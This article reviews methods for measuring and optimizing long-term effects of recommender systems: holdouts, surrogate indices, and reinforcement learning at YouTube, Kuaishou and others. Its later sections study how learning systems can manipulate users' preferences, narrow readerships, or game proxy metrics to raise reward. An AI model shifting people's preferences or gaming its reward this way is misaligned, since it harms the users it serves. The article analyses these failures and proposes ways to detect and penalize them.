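A long experiment mixes the immediate response to a changed page with the change in users' habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) presents a way to separate the two, developed at Google. The researchers were studying "ads blindness", in which people learn from poor ads to ignore later ones. Seasons and updates to other systems kept altering the immediate response, and these changes could be larger than the learning they wanted to measure.

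They solved this by showing both groups the same page after the experiment, so that any remaining difference has to come from what people learned earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group spent three months with 10% more ads per page. Afterward, this group clicks on 4.4% of the ads it sees and the control group on 5%, a drop of 12%. If the extra ads were as good as the others, they raised clicks by 10% at first. But once people have learned to ignore ads, clicks per page are 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.97 times the original number, a loss of 3%.

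To track users' learning as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added a second experiment that shows the new page to a new random group every day. This group sees the same page as the long-term group and differs only in its history, which is almost always of seeing the old page. Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click approached a new level exponentially, with a common learning rate.

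Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they worked on the product themselves. Three months may be too short for other services. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on the music service Pandora, where the effects of increased advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

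The method is harder to apply to a personalized feed. Two groups with different histories would get different items even from the same ranking system, because the system has also learned from those histories.

### The surrogate index

Few teams can wait a year for results, so many use a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that predicts an effect on a long-term outcome. The simplest surrogate is the same outcome measured over a shorter period, such as visits in the first two weeks instead of over six months. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several measures.

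The method needs two datasets. The experiment records each person's group $W$ (1 for the new ranking, 0 for the old), short-term measures $S$ and earlier characteristics $X$, but the long-term outcome $Y$ is still in the future. An older dataset contains $S$, $X$ and $Y$ for people who were not in the experiment. Analysts first use the older data to fit a model of the expected outcome, which is the surrogate index:

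$$h(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$$

They then calculate $h$ for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the two groups. If $W$ is random, the estimated effect is

$$\tau = E[h(S,X) \mid W=1] - E[h(S,X) \mid W=0]$$

To see when this equals the true effect, start with the average outcome in group $w$:

$$E[Y \mid W=w] = E\big[E[Y \mid S,X,W=w] \,\big|\, W=w\big] = E\big[E[Y \mid S,X] \,\big|\, W=w\big] = E[h(S,X) \mid W=w]$$

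The first step only averages over $S$ and $X$, so it always holds. The second requires *surrogacy*, which means that among people with the same short-term measures and characteristics, knowing which group they were in does not help predict their outcome. The last requires *comparability*, which means that people with the same measures and characteristics have the same expected outcome in the older data as in the experiment.

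Suppose that in a linear model fitted to the older data, each extra active day in the first two weeks is associated with 1.5 more active days in month six, and each press of "not interested" with 0.4 fewer. If a new ranking adds 0.02 active days and 0.01 presses per person, its predicted effect is 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.026 more active days per person in month six.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year data. They could check the estimate only because they also had the real outcomes. Researchers can't test surrogacy and comparability with the two datasets alone, since neither contains both $W$ and $Y$.

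### How a surrogate can rise while the outcome falls

Suppose a platform uses heavy watching in the first two weeks as a surrogate for whether people still use the app after a year. A new ranking promotes quarrels, which people watch for longer but later regret watching.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who watch heavily | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy watchers who stay for a year | 80% | 60% |
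| Light watchers who stay for a year | 50% | 50% |
| Retention predicted by the index | 62% | 68% |
| Actual retention | 62% | 56% |

The index applies the old 80% to the new heavy watchers and predicts a gain of six percentage points, but the platform loses six. Surrogacy fails because heavy watching no longer predicts the outcome as it did before. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative ads that clicks predict purchases, and wrongly concludes that a clickbait ad is a success. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce the error. A platform could add survey answers to its index for the same reason.

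The index can also fail when the ranking affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Chen (2026) gives an example in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*. Let $W$ be 1 under the new ranking and 0 otherwise, and let $U$ be a person's free time, which increases both early watching, $S = W + U$, and later visits, $Y = S + U$. The new ranking raises watching by 1 and therefore visits by 1. In older data without the new ranking, $S = U$, so $Y = 2S$. The index then predicts an effect of 2, twice the true one, because it counts the effect of free time on visits as an effect of watching.

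Such errors can be serious and still go unnoticed. Chen hid most of the outcomes in an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and tried to recover the effect. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for the problem detected it in just 11% of trials. The check did detect a similar failure in an advertising experiment with about 14 million users.

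Chen recommends using whatever long-term outcomes are already available. People who entered the experiment first reach the end of the waiting period first, so analysts can use their outcomes to correct the predictions for everyone else. If the index predicts an effect of 0.30 for all users and 0.28 for the early entrants, whose actual effect is 0.10, the simplest corrected estimate is 0.30 + (0.10 − 0.28) = 0.12. This is the same idea as the doubly robust estimator for missing ratings. It works only if the early entrants resemble the others, and it can't reveal effects that take longer to appear than the early entrants have spent in the experiment.

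### Surrogates in practice

Netflix has published an encouraging check. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used the first 14 days of data to predict 63-day results for 1,098 versions of its personalization algorithms. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the actual results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right in those cases. (One of the figures must be slightly off. The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, so the two methods can't have agreed in more than 92.5%.)

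Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all changes with a significant benefit after 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for the missed improvements, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many.

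However, the long-term outcome was a daily average over 63 days, and the first 14 days make up 22% of it, so some of the agreement is automatic. Two months is also short compared with the two years after which Facebook's result had reversed.

Workshop participants found it hard to find a surrogate that worked better than the short-term version of the outcome. They distrusted elaborate indices because nobody could explain to decision-makers why an index had changed. They also preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to ones learned from ordinary user histories, where differences between users, such as how much free time they have, distort the results. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods based on such histories sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong.

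If an experiment's treated group happens to contain more enthusiasts, its short-term and long-term results will both look good even when the change did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences make the surrogate seem to predict the long-term outcome. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into halves and compare the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other. Few companies have enough long experiments to do this well. Sigerson and colleagues cite recent work at Meta (2026) on predicting long-term changes from past experiments, and at Netflix (2025) on testing which launch rules would have led to the best long-term results.

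A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. One participant described a team that knows activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity rises, but because of notifications that were absent from the older data. The same risk arises when a surrogate becomes the reward for a learning system, an approach that *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reviews.

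### Sample sizes for satisfaction and well-being

Platforms could measure satisfaction or well-being after six months instead of retention, but the effects are usually too small to detect. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so

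$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) requires about 6,300 survey respondents per group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 SD requires about 157,000. If 2% of the people asked respond, detecting the smaller effect means asking almost 8 million people per group.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically affect broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in well-being. A survey of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD if the two groups are equal, or 0.03 SD if only a tenth of the people are in the holdout. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

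An average can also hide serious harm to a small share of users. If a ranking lowers the well-being of 2% of users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average falls by 0.01 standard deviations, even though the harm would affect 20 million people on a platform with a billion users. Facebook's survey would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop that small, even with equal groups.

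Satisfaction with the platform is nearly as hard to change. In another 2018 test, Facebook's new ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Platforms can learn more by asking about the particular experience they are trying to change. When Instagram hid like counts, users reported 2% fewer negative comparisons with others, but their general well-being did not change.

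### Effects on other people, and the limits of retention

These experiments compare two groups of users, so they miss effects that reach both. Suppose a new ranking makes people write fewer comments, and comments from friends bring people back to the app. In a random half-and-half test, about half of each user's friends have the new ranking. Both groups then receive fewer comments and visit less often, so the difference between them shows almost none of the loss. Creators have little reason to change what they make for a test on 1% of viewers, but may do so after a full launch. Comparing users also doesn't measure harm to people who don't use the platform, such as the target of a false rumour.

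Even a perfect experiment on retention would measure only whether people come back. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, users keep visiting until a visit has negative value for them, so a holdout of any length would miss any earlier loss in value. The long-term gains at YouTube and Facebook suggest that people prefer feeds with less clickbait, but they don't show how much better off those people were.

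The surrogate index would work just as well with a different outcome, such as whether people say a year later that their time on the app was well spent. A platform would still need long experiments and many survey answers to check the index's predictions.

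## Reinforcement learning for long-term user value

Holdouts and surrogates help a platform evaluate an existing ranking. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses later outcomes in training, so the system learns which recommendations lead to more reward over days or weeks.

### The sequential problem

RL treats a person's use of a platform as a series of steps. At step $t$ the system has a *state* $s_t$, which summarizes the user's history and circumstances such as the time of day. It shows a *slate* $A_t$, the set of items on the screen. The user's response produces a reward $r_t$, for instance seconds watched, and leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to show in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

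$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In the invented feed, the quarrel clip has an expected watch time of 18 seconds and the cooking lesson 15. Suppose the user returns next week with probability 0.5 after the quarrel and 0.6 after the lesson, and watches for 60 seconds on that visit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per week, the quarrel's value is 18 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 60 = 45 and the lesson's is 15 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 60 = 47.4. Ranking by immediate response puts the quarrel first, but ranking by the discounted sum puts the lesson first when $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

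The reward is still watch time, so the policy chooses the lesson only because it increases total watch time. A policy can also increase that total by changing what the user wants, which doesn't help a system that optimizes only for the next response.

### YouTube's policy gradient

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained one of YouTube's candidate generators with RL. Their policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives each of millions of videos a probability of being recommended. For every recommendation $a_t$ in the log, the REINFORCE algorithm moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

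$$R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward from that point on. The gradient points toward making the video more likely in that state, so videos followed by a lot of reward get a bigger push.

This works only if the policy being trained also chose the videos in the log. YouTube's logs came from a mixture of older policies and other generators, called $\beta$. Chen and colleagues show the problem in a simulation with ten items, where item $i$ has reward $i$. The old policy shows the worst items most often, choosing item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$. Without a correction, the new policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward times old exposure, $i(11-i)$. The best and worst items are then each shown 4.5% of the time, and the two middle items 13.6% each.

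The remedy is an *importance weight*, which extends propensity weighting from single clicks to sequences. The exact weight multiplies the ratio $\pi/\beta$ for the current recommendation by the ratios for all later ones. If the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, the weight would be 1,024, and a few such sequences would dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore keep only the current ratio, accepting a small bias, and cap it at about 20. In a live test, raising the cap to about 148 cut watch time by 0.52%.

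A further correction is needed because the page shows several videos at once. Suppose the system draws $K$ videos from the policy and removes duplicates. A video then appears with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$, and differentiating this with respect to $\pi$ gives the multiplier

$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K = 16$, a video with a probability of 0.001 gets a multiplier of 15.8, one at 0.1 gets 3.3, and one at 0.3 gets 0.08. A video at 0.3 already has a 99.7% chance of appearing, so raising its probability would only take room from other videos. The derivation assumes that a user engages with at most one video on the page, and that the reward from that video doesn't depend on the others shown.

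In live tests, the importance weight nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old system's top ranks. Watch time did not change significantly, but people viewed 0.53% more videos. The top-$K$ multiplier then raised watch time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains can't simply be added, because each version became the control for the next.

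Chen and colleagues took the extra videos in the first test as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, but by that standard users enjoyed themselves slightly less in the second test. They describe the goal as long-term satisfaction, but the reward covered only 4 to 10 hours, so a system trained this way can learn that a video leads to more watching that evening but not that it brings someone back the next week.

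### SlateQ

Another approach is to estimate the long-term value of each possible slate and show the best one. The difficulty is the number of slates. Choosing 3 items out of 20 gives 1,140 slates, and choosing 10 out of 100 gives about 17 trillion. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, solve this with a method called SlateQ, which needs two assumptions:

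- The user picks one item from the slate, or none.
- The reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked.

Let $\bar Q(s,i)$ be the long-term value of a user in state $s$ consuming item $i$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Because the unpicked items have no effect, the value of a slate is the average of its items' values, weighted by the chance of each choice:

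$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i)$$

The system now has to learn one value per item and state, plus a model of how users choose. In the usual choice model, each item has an appeal $v$, and the chance that a user picks it is its appeal divided by the total appeal of the slate, including the option of picking nothing. Suppose picking nothing has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.

| Item | Appeal | Long-term value | Appeal × value |
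|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel clip | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| Cooking lesson | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Friend's photo | 2 | 50 | 100 |

A slate with the quarrel and the lesson is worth (240 + 180)/10 = 42, while one with the lesson and the photo is worth (180 + 100)/6 = 46.7. The best pair leaves out the quarrel, the most clickable item, because it would draw people away from the lesson. Ie and colleagues show how to find the best slate exactly with linear programming. A faster method takes the items with the highest product of appeal and value, but here it picks the quarrel and the lesson. Adding items one at a time and recalculating after each gives the lesson and the photo.

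SlateQ updates its value estimate after each pick, without waiting to observe all of the user's later behavior. Suppose the lesson's current value is 90, the user watches for 60 seconds, and the system estimates the value of the slate on the next visit at 42. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the new target is 60 + 0.9 × 42 = 97.8. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to that target, from 90 to about 90.8.

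Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage for three weeks, using the shortcut to build slates. They replaced the prediction of immediate engagement with the estimate of long-term engagement and left the other ranking terms unchanged. Engagement time rose significantly and stayed higher throughout the test. Because the test measured engagement, it supports the claim that optimizing for the long term increases engagement, but it doesn't show whether users were better off. SlateQ also assumes that a user picks a single item from each slate, which fits a homepage better than a full-screen app, where people watch several recommended videos in a row.

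### What production systems use now

By 2026, several large platforms had settled on a simpler method than full RL. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a language model. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each short-term engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, and the training loss gives more weight to engagements with high estimates. Netflix chose this method because it is simpler, cheaper and more stable. But it relies on correlations in past data, so it can fail in the same way as a surrogate index.

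Pinterest also trains on signals that arrive sooner than retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes using signals such as negative reactions and "rabbit holes" from one pin to the next, and reports that this raised both engagement and retention in a long-running live test.

Generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec use RL or preference optimization. *ReAlign* (2026) describes similar methods for shopping search and advertising that train a model to favour lists with higher rewards. This training optimizes only for outcomes within the period the reward covers. For longer sequences, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) adds up rewards over a session and restores some of the later ratios that Chen and colleagues dropped.

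### Predicted satisfaction as the reward

All of these methods need someone to choose the reward. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025, first presented at a workshop in 2021), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues added survey answers to the reward of a REINFORCE recommender on a large commercial platform. In more than two million surveyed interactions, people who had finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently. Only about 2% of users responded to a survey, so they trained a network to predict the chance that a user would give an item four or five stars.

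The reward is engagement multiplied by the chance of satisfaction, or zero if that chance is below 0.75. A video watched for 100 seconds with a 0.9 chance of satisfaction gets a reward of 90, while one watched for 200 seconds with a 0.7 chance gets zero. Without the cut-off, the second video would have got 140, more than the first. In live tests, multiplying without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

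In a test of over a month, the cut-off raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.23% and lowered unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%. Real survey answers were too rare, so a second model classified which engagement was satisfied. That model was built separately, but Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that one of their design choices worked better because it matched how the second model was trained. The other results are therefore more convincing. Dismissals fell by 3.03% and dislikes by 1.11%, although neither was part of the satisfaction model, and one- and two-star survey answers fell by 1.89%.

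The reward still consists of judgements about single items. Someone can be satisfied with every clip and regret the three hours they took.

### Time until the next visit

In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) tried to optimize retention directly at Kuaishou. For each request, their learned policy sets the eight weights that the value model gives to predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The value model then scores the videos, and the app shows the six with the highest scores. Staff usually choose one set of weights for everyone, but the policy can vary them by user and by moment.

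The policy is trained to minimize the discounted sum of the gaps between sessions. Discounting applies only from one session to the next, not between requests within a session. If each request were discounted by a factor of 0.95, a gap that followed 50 requests would count for only about 8% of its length when the policy handled the first request.

A gap also depends on many things besides the feed. To reduce this noise, Cai and colleagues divide each gap by the gap a model predicted for that session. A return after 12 hours when the model predicted 8 scores 1.5, and a return after 120 hours when it predicted 150 scores 0.8. They train separate policies for very active and less active users, since people who return often anyway would otherwise dominate. Rewards that come hours or days later are hard to learn from, so they also add immediate rewards for watch time and interactions.

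Compared with a standard search for good weights, the policy eventually increased app openings by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. At Kuaishou, 0.01% is a significant change in retention. The gains took about 100 days to level off, so a two-week test would have missed most of them.

This is strong evidence that a platform can train for retention. The retention and immediate terms in the objective have equal weights, but the retention term is built from ratios capped at 3 and the immediate term from seconds of watching. Unless the system rescales them, watch time may still have the larger influence. Cai and colleagues also assume that retention reflects satisfaction, but the policy would score very well on a person who checks the app every hour out of habit, whether or not that person is satisfied.

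### Return visits as evidence of value

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate habit from value by looking at when people return. They distinguish impulsive decisions ("System 1") from decisions based on utility ("System 2"), and assume that the pull of an impulse fades quickly while the effect of real utility lasts. In a simplified version of their model, the rate at which a person opens the app at time $t$ is

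$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_j < t}\left[a_j\, e^{-(t-t_j)/\tau_1} + b_j\, e^{-(t-t_j)/\tau_2}\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a base rate, $t_j$ is the time of an earlier visit, $a_j$ is that visit's impulsive pull and $b_j$ is its utility. If impulses fade over a day ($\tau_1 = 1$) and utility over a month ($\tau_2 = 30$), then 0.1% of the impulsive pull and 79% of the effect of utility remain after a week, so returns after a week are almost entirely evidence of utility. Agarwal and colleagues show that visit data can separate the two terms under the model's assumptions, and test the method on synthetic data.

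The method can detect a passing temptation, but it treats a lasting compulsion as value. A man might watch betting clips whenever he is bored and wish he didn't, with each visit strengthening a habit that takes a month to fade. The slow term accounts for his visits, so the model assigns the clips high utility for him. Another user with the same $\lambda(t)$ may actually value the clips. The probability of a visit log depends only on $\lambda(t)$, so no amount of visit data could distinguish the two users.

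Such habits probably exist. The people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that past use raises later use for some time. They may also have found that they didn't miss it. The model can fail in the other direction, since someone who finds a perfect guide to fixing a tap may have no reason to come back.

A gap between visits can also mean different things under different models. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models users who return more often when recommendations are useful but lose interest with extended use, so a user who stays away may be tired of content they value. We can't tell from visit times alone which model is right for a given person. Asking people whether they want to use the app less, or seeing who limits their own use, would at least help identify compulsive users.

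### Delay, noise and simulated users

Even if every return showed value, the system would still have to work out which recommendation caused it. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), from Pinterest, notes that people may come back to saved content weeks later, and that they may do so because of notifications, the interface or a change in what they are looking for. The effect of a single item is also tiny. If one video raised the chance of a return from 60% to 60.1%, an experiment would need about 3.8 million people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Models therefore have to pool evidence across similar videos and users, which can hide the unusual item that matters.

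Live learning is slow and exposes real users to bad policies, so many researchers train and test on simulated users instead. Chen and colleagues thought it unworkable to simulate YouTube's users realistically. Cai and colleagues built a simulator from logs, with models of how users respond, when they leave and on which day they return. These models are least reliable for feeds unlike those in the logs, and a new policy is likely to try such feeds. *ROLeR* (2024) finds that most such models predict rewards inaccurately because the data are too sparse.

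A simulator's assumptions can also determine the result. In the simulator Ie and colleagues used, satisfying items leave users with more time for the rest of the session, so a policy that lengthens sessions will tend to find satisfying items. If the simulated users had the two selves of the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the same policy could lengthen sessions by finding moreish items. Ie and colleagues did test SlateQ on users who choose from the slate differently than it assumes. SlateQ still beat the short-sighted ranker, with returns 4.1% to 4.8% above those of random recommendations, compared with 2.3% for the ranker. But the test kept the assumption that satisfying items lengthen sessions.

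Some evaluations assume that engagement reflects satisfaction without testing whether it does. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) scores its method by cumulative reward and by how long simulated users keep interacting. It treats longer interaction as a sign of satisfaction, so it would count the man with the betting clips among the most satisfied users.

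Language models may make simulated users more lifelike. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) proposes replacing live A/B tests with agents that look at the pages, remember what they did and get tired, though their tiredness still follows a rule the designers wrote. A sensible test would be to rerun past experiments on such agents, including those at YouTube and Facebook whose early results later reversed, and see whether the agents reproduce the reversals.

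## When recommendations change the preferences they measure

A recommender trained on long-term outcomes can raise its total by serving a person's tastes better or by changing those tastes, and the log shows more watching in both cases. Suppose a woman played two cooking videos in March and forty in June. At least four things could explain the increase:

- The recommender learned a taste she already had. She always liked cooking, but in March the app rarely showed it to her.
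- She was in a temporary mood. She had guests in June and will lose interest by August.
- The videos informed her. She had always wanted quick dinners and found out how to make them.
- The videos changed what she wants. She had no wish to cook before and has one now.

Only the last is a *preference shift*, a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the recommender showed. It can be hard to distinguish from informing, since someone who discovers that betting is exciting gains a belief and a desire to bet at the same time. The celebrity bedtime clips that raised late-night viewing for eight weeks are a real example of this ambiguity, because the data fit both better matching and a change in what users wanted.

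### Why a long horizon rewards influence

In this invented example, a user has either varied tastes or a strong taste for quarrels. At each session, the app shows either a mixed feed or only quarrels, and that feed determines the user's taste at the next session.

| Current taste | Mixed feed | Quarrels only |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 15 minutes, taste stays varied | 4 minutes, user becomes a quarrel fan |
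| Quarrels | 5 minutes, taste becomes varied | 20 minutes, user stays a quarrel fan |

A one-step policy shows the varied user a mixed feed, because 15 is more than 4, and the user never changes. Over $n$ sessions this yields $15n$ minutes, while showing only quarrels yields $4 + 20(n-1)$. Quarrels are slightly behind after three sessions (44 minutes against 45) but ahead after four (64 against 60), and after ten they lead by 184 to 150. With endless sessions and a discount factor $\gamma$, the policy that converts the user wins if

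$$4 + \frac{20\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{15}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if } \gamma > \frac{11}{16} \approx 0.69$$

The system adds up minutes, and a minute from a user it has turned into a quarrel fan counts the same as any other, so it can create quarrel fans without anyone intending it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning generally work this way, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. They prove a general version for models in which a user can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch.

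Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve this problem. If the user in the example already prefers quarrels, the one-step policy keeps showing quarrels. Carroll and colleagues also model clickbait, which gets an immediate response but makes people trust later recommendations less. In that model, a one-step policy chooses clickbait that a longer-horizon policy avoids.

### Short-sighted learners in an outer loop

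Even a system trained only on immediate responses can acquire an incentive to influence its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in its own input data. For a news recommender, this includes changes in what readers want and in which readers stay. If a reader picks politics and sport equally often, no system can predict the choice correctly more than half the time, but a reader who picks politics nine times out of ten is predictable 90% of the time. The recommender can therefore improve its accuracy by making readers' choices more one-sided or by driving away those who are harder to predict.

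Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it would not. The incentive is *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

To see when training reveals an incentive, they used a small game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The rewards are:

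| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect every time, even though constant defection yields −0.5 per round and constant cooperation yields 0. Cooperating represents shifting a user's preferences, because it lowers reward now and raises it later.

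Plain short-sighted learners nearly always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Their own training never rewarded cooperation, but a learner that happened to cooperate in one round scored better in the next, so the outer loop copied it.

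Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop ran after every round. A learner that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the round before, so cooperators tend to score well. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed in a similar way without an outer loop. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to ignore the future. It usually repeated its last move, so it was mostly comparing repeated cooperation, which scored 0, with repeated defection, which scored −0.5.

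Platforms also have outer loops. A team might train its rankers only on immediate clicks but keep the version with the best retention after six months. That choice could favour a ranker that changes its users' preferences, even if nobody on the team intended it.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from its influence, so another learner gets the benefit. In the game, this lowered cooperation to close to the level of plain learners, although it still reached 20% in some small populations. A platform could do something similar by assigning each user to a different experimental ranker every day. But then no ranker would get credit for keeping users' trust either, and the platform could no longer run the long comparisons that showed the benefits of demoting clickbait.

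Context swapping also failed in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article always raises interest in similar articles, and readers visit more often when the top article interests them more. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than plain training, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The readership typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Below 60% accuracy, however, population-based training caused less shift than plain training. The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can accelerate it but is not evidence that real readers change this way.

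### Estimating and penalizing a shift

Another approach, proposed by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, is to measure the shift and penalize it before a recommender goes live. They train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. It infers the preferences that would best explain each choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a slate of items, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

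They then need a baseline to compare the simulated preferences with. Let $u_t$ be the user's preferences at step $t$ under the new recommender, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the baseline preferences, and $x_t$ the chosen item, all as lists of numbers. The size of the shift is

$$D = \sum_t E\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The paper compares the changed user with two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random (which it calls "natural" shifts). If the changed user values a clip at 8 and the baseline user would have valued it at 2, the clip adds 6 to $D$. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of an item's values under the user's current preferences and both baselines.

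The table shows the total value of the chosen items to simulated users over ten steps.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had produced, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original preferences. The one-step recommender caused a milder version of the same shift in preferences. The penalty removed most of the problem in the long-horizon case but lowered engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would probably matter a great deal to a platform that counts a 0.1% gain as a success.

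These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a platform would not have. With preferences estimated from logs, the penalized recommender still scored higher, but the estimates overstated the value of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender. Its estimated value by initial preferences was 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. The method also relies on the assumed rule for how users choose, so, like the model of return visits, it can treat a compulsion as a preference.

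Carroll and colleagues made users with certain tastes more predictable in the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Whose preferences should count

Neither people's initial preferences nor the preferences they would form from random recommendations provide a neutral baseline. Holding people to their initial preferences treats every change of mind as damage, and nobody's tastes naturally develop from watching random videos. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives and found that each can either reward influence people would object to or rule out almost any action.

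Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. Being shown one is worth −100 to him now, but would be worth +100 if he became a believer. Showing him nothing is worth 0. One exposure makes him a believer, and he goes back to his old self if the exposures stop. The main candidates for whose judgement should count are:

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
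| The earlier self | The system should do what the person asked for | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| The self at each moment | That is the self who has the experience | The system converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The later self | People often judge better in hindsight | The system converts Bob even with a single step |
| The unmanipulated self | People also change without the system | Somebody has to guess how, and the system can't help Bob improve on that path |
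| An ideal self | Some preferences are better than others | Somebody has to choose the ideal |
| Every possible self | No version of the person is worse off | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Acting on a person's earlier preferences can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his current ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to dislike it.

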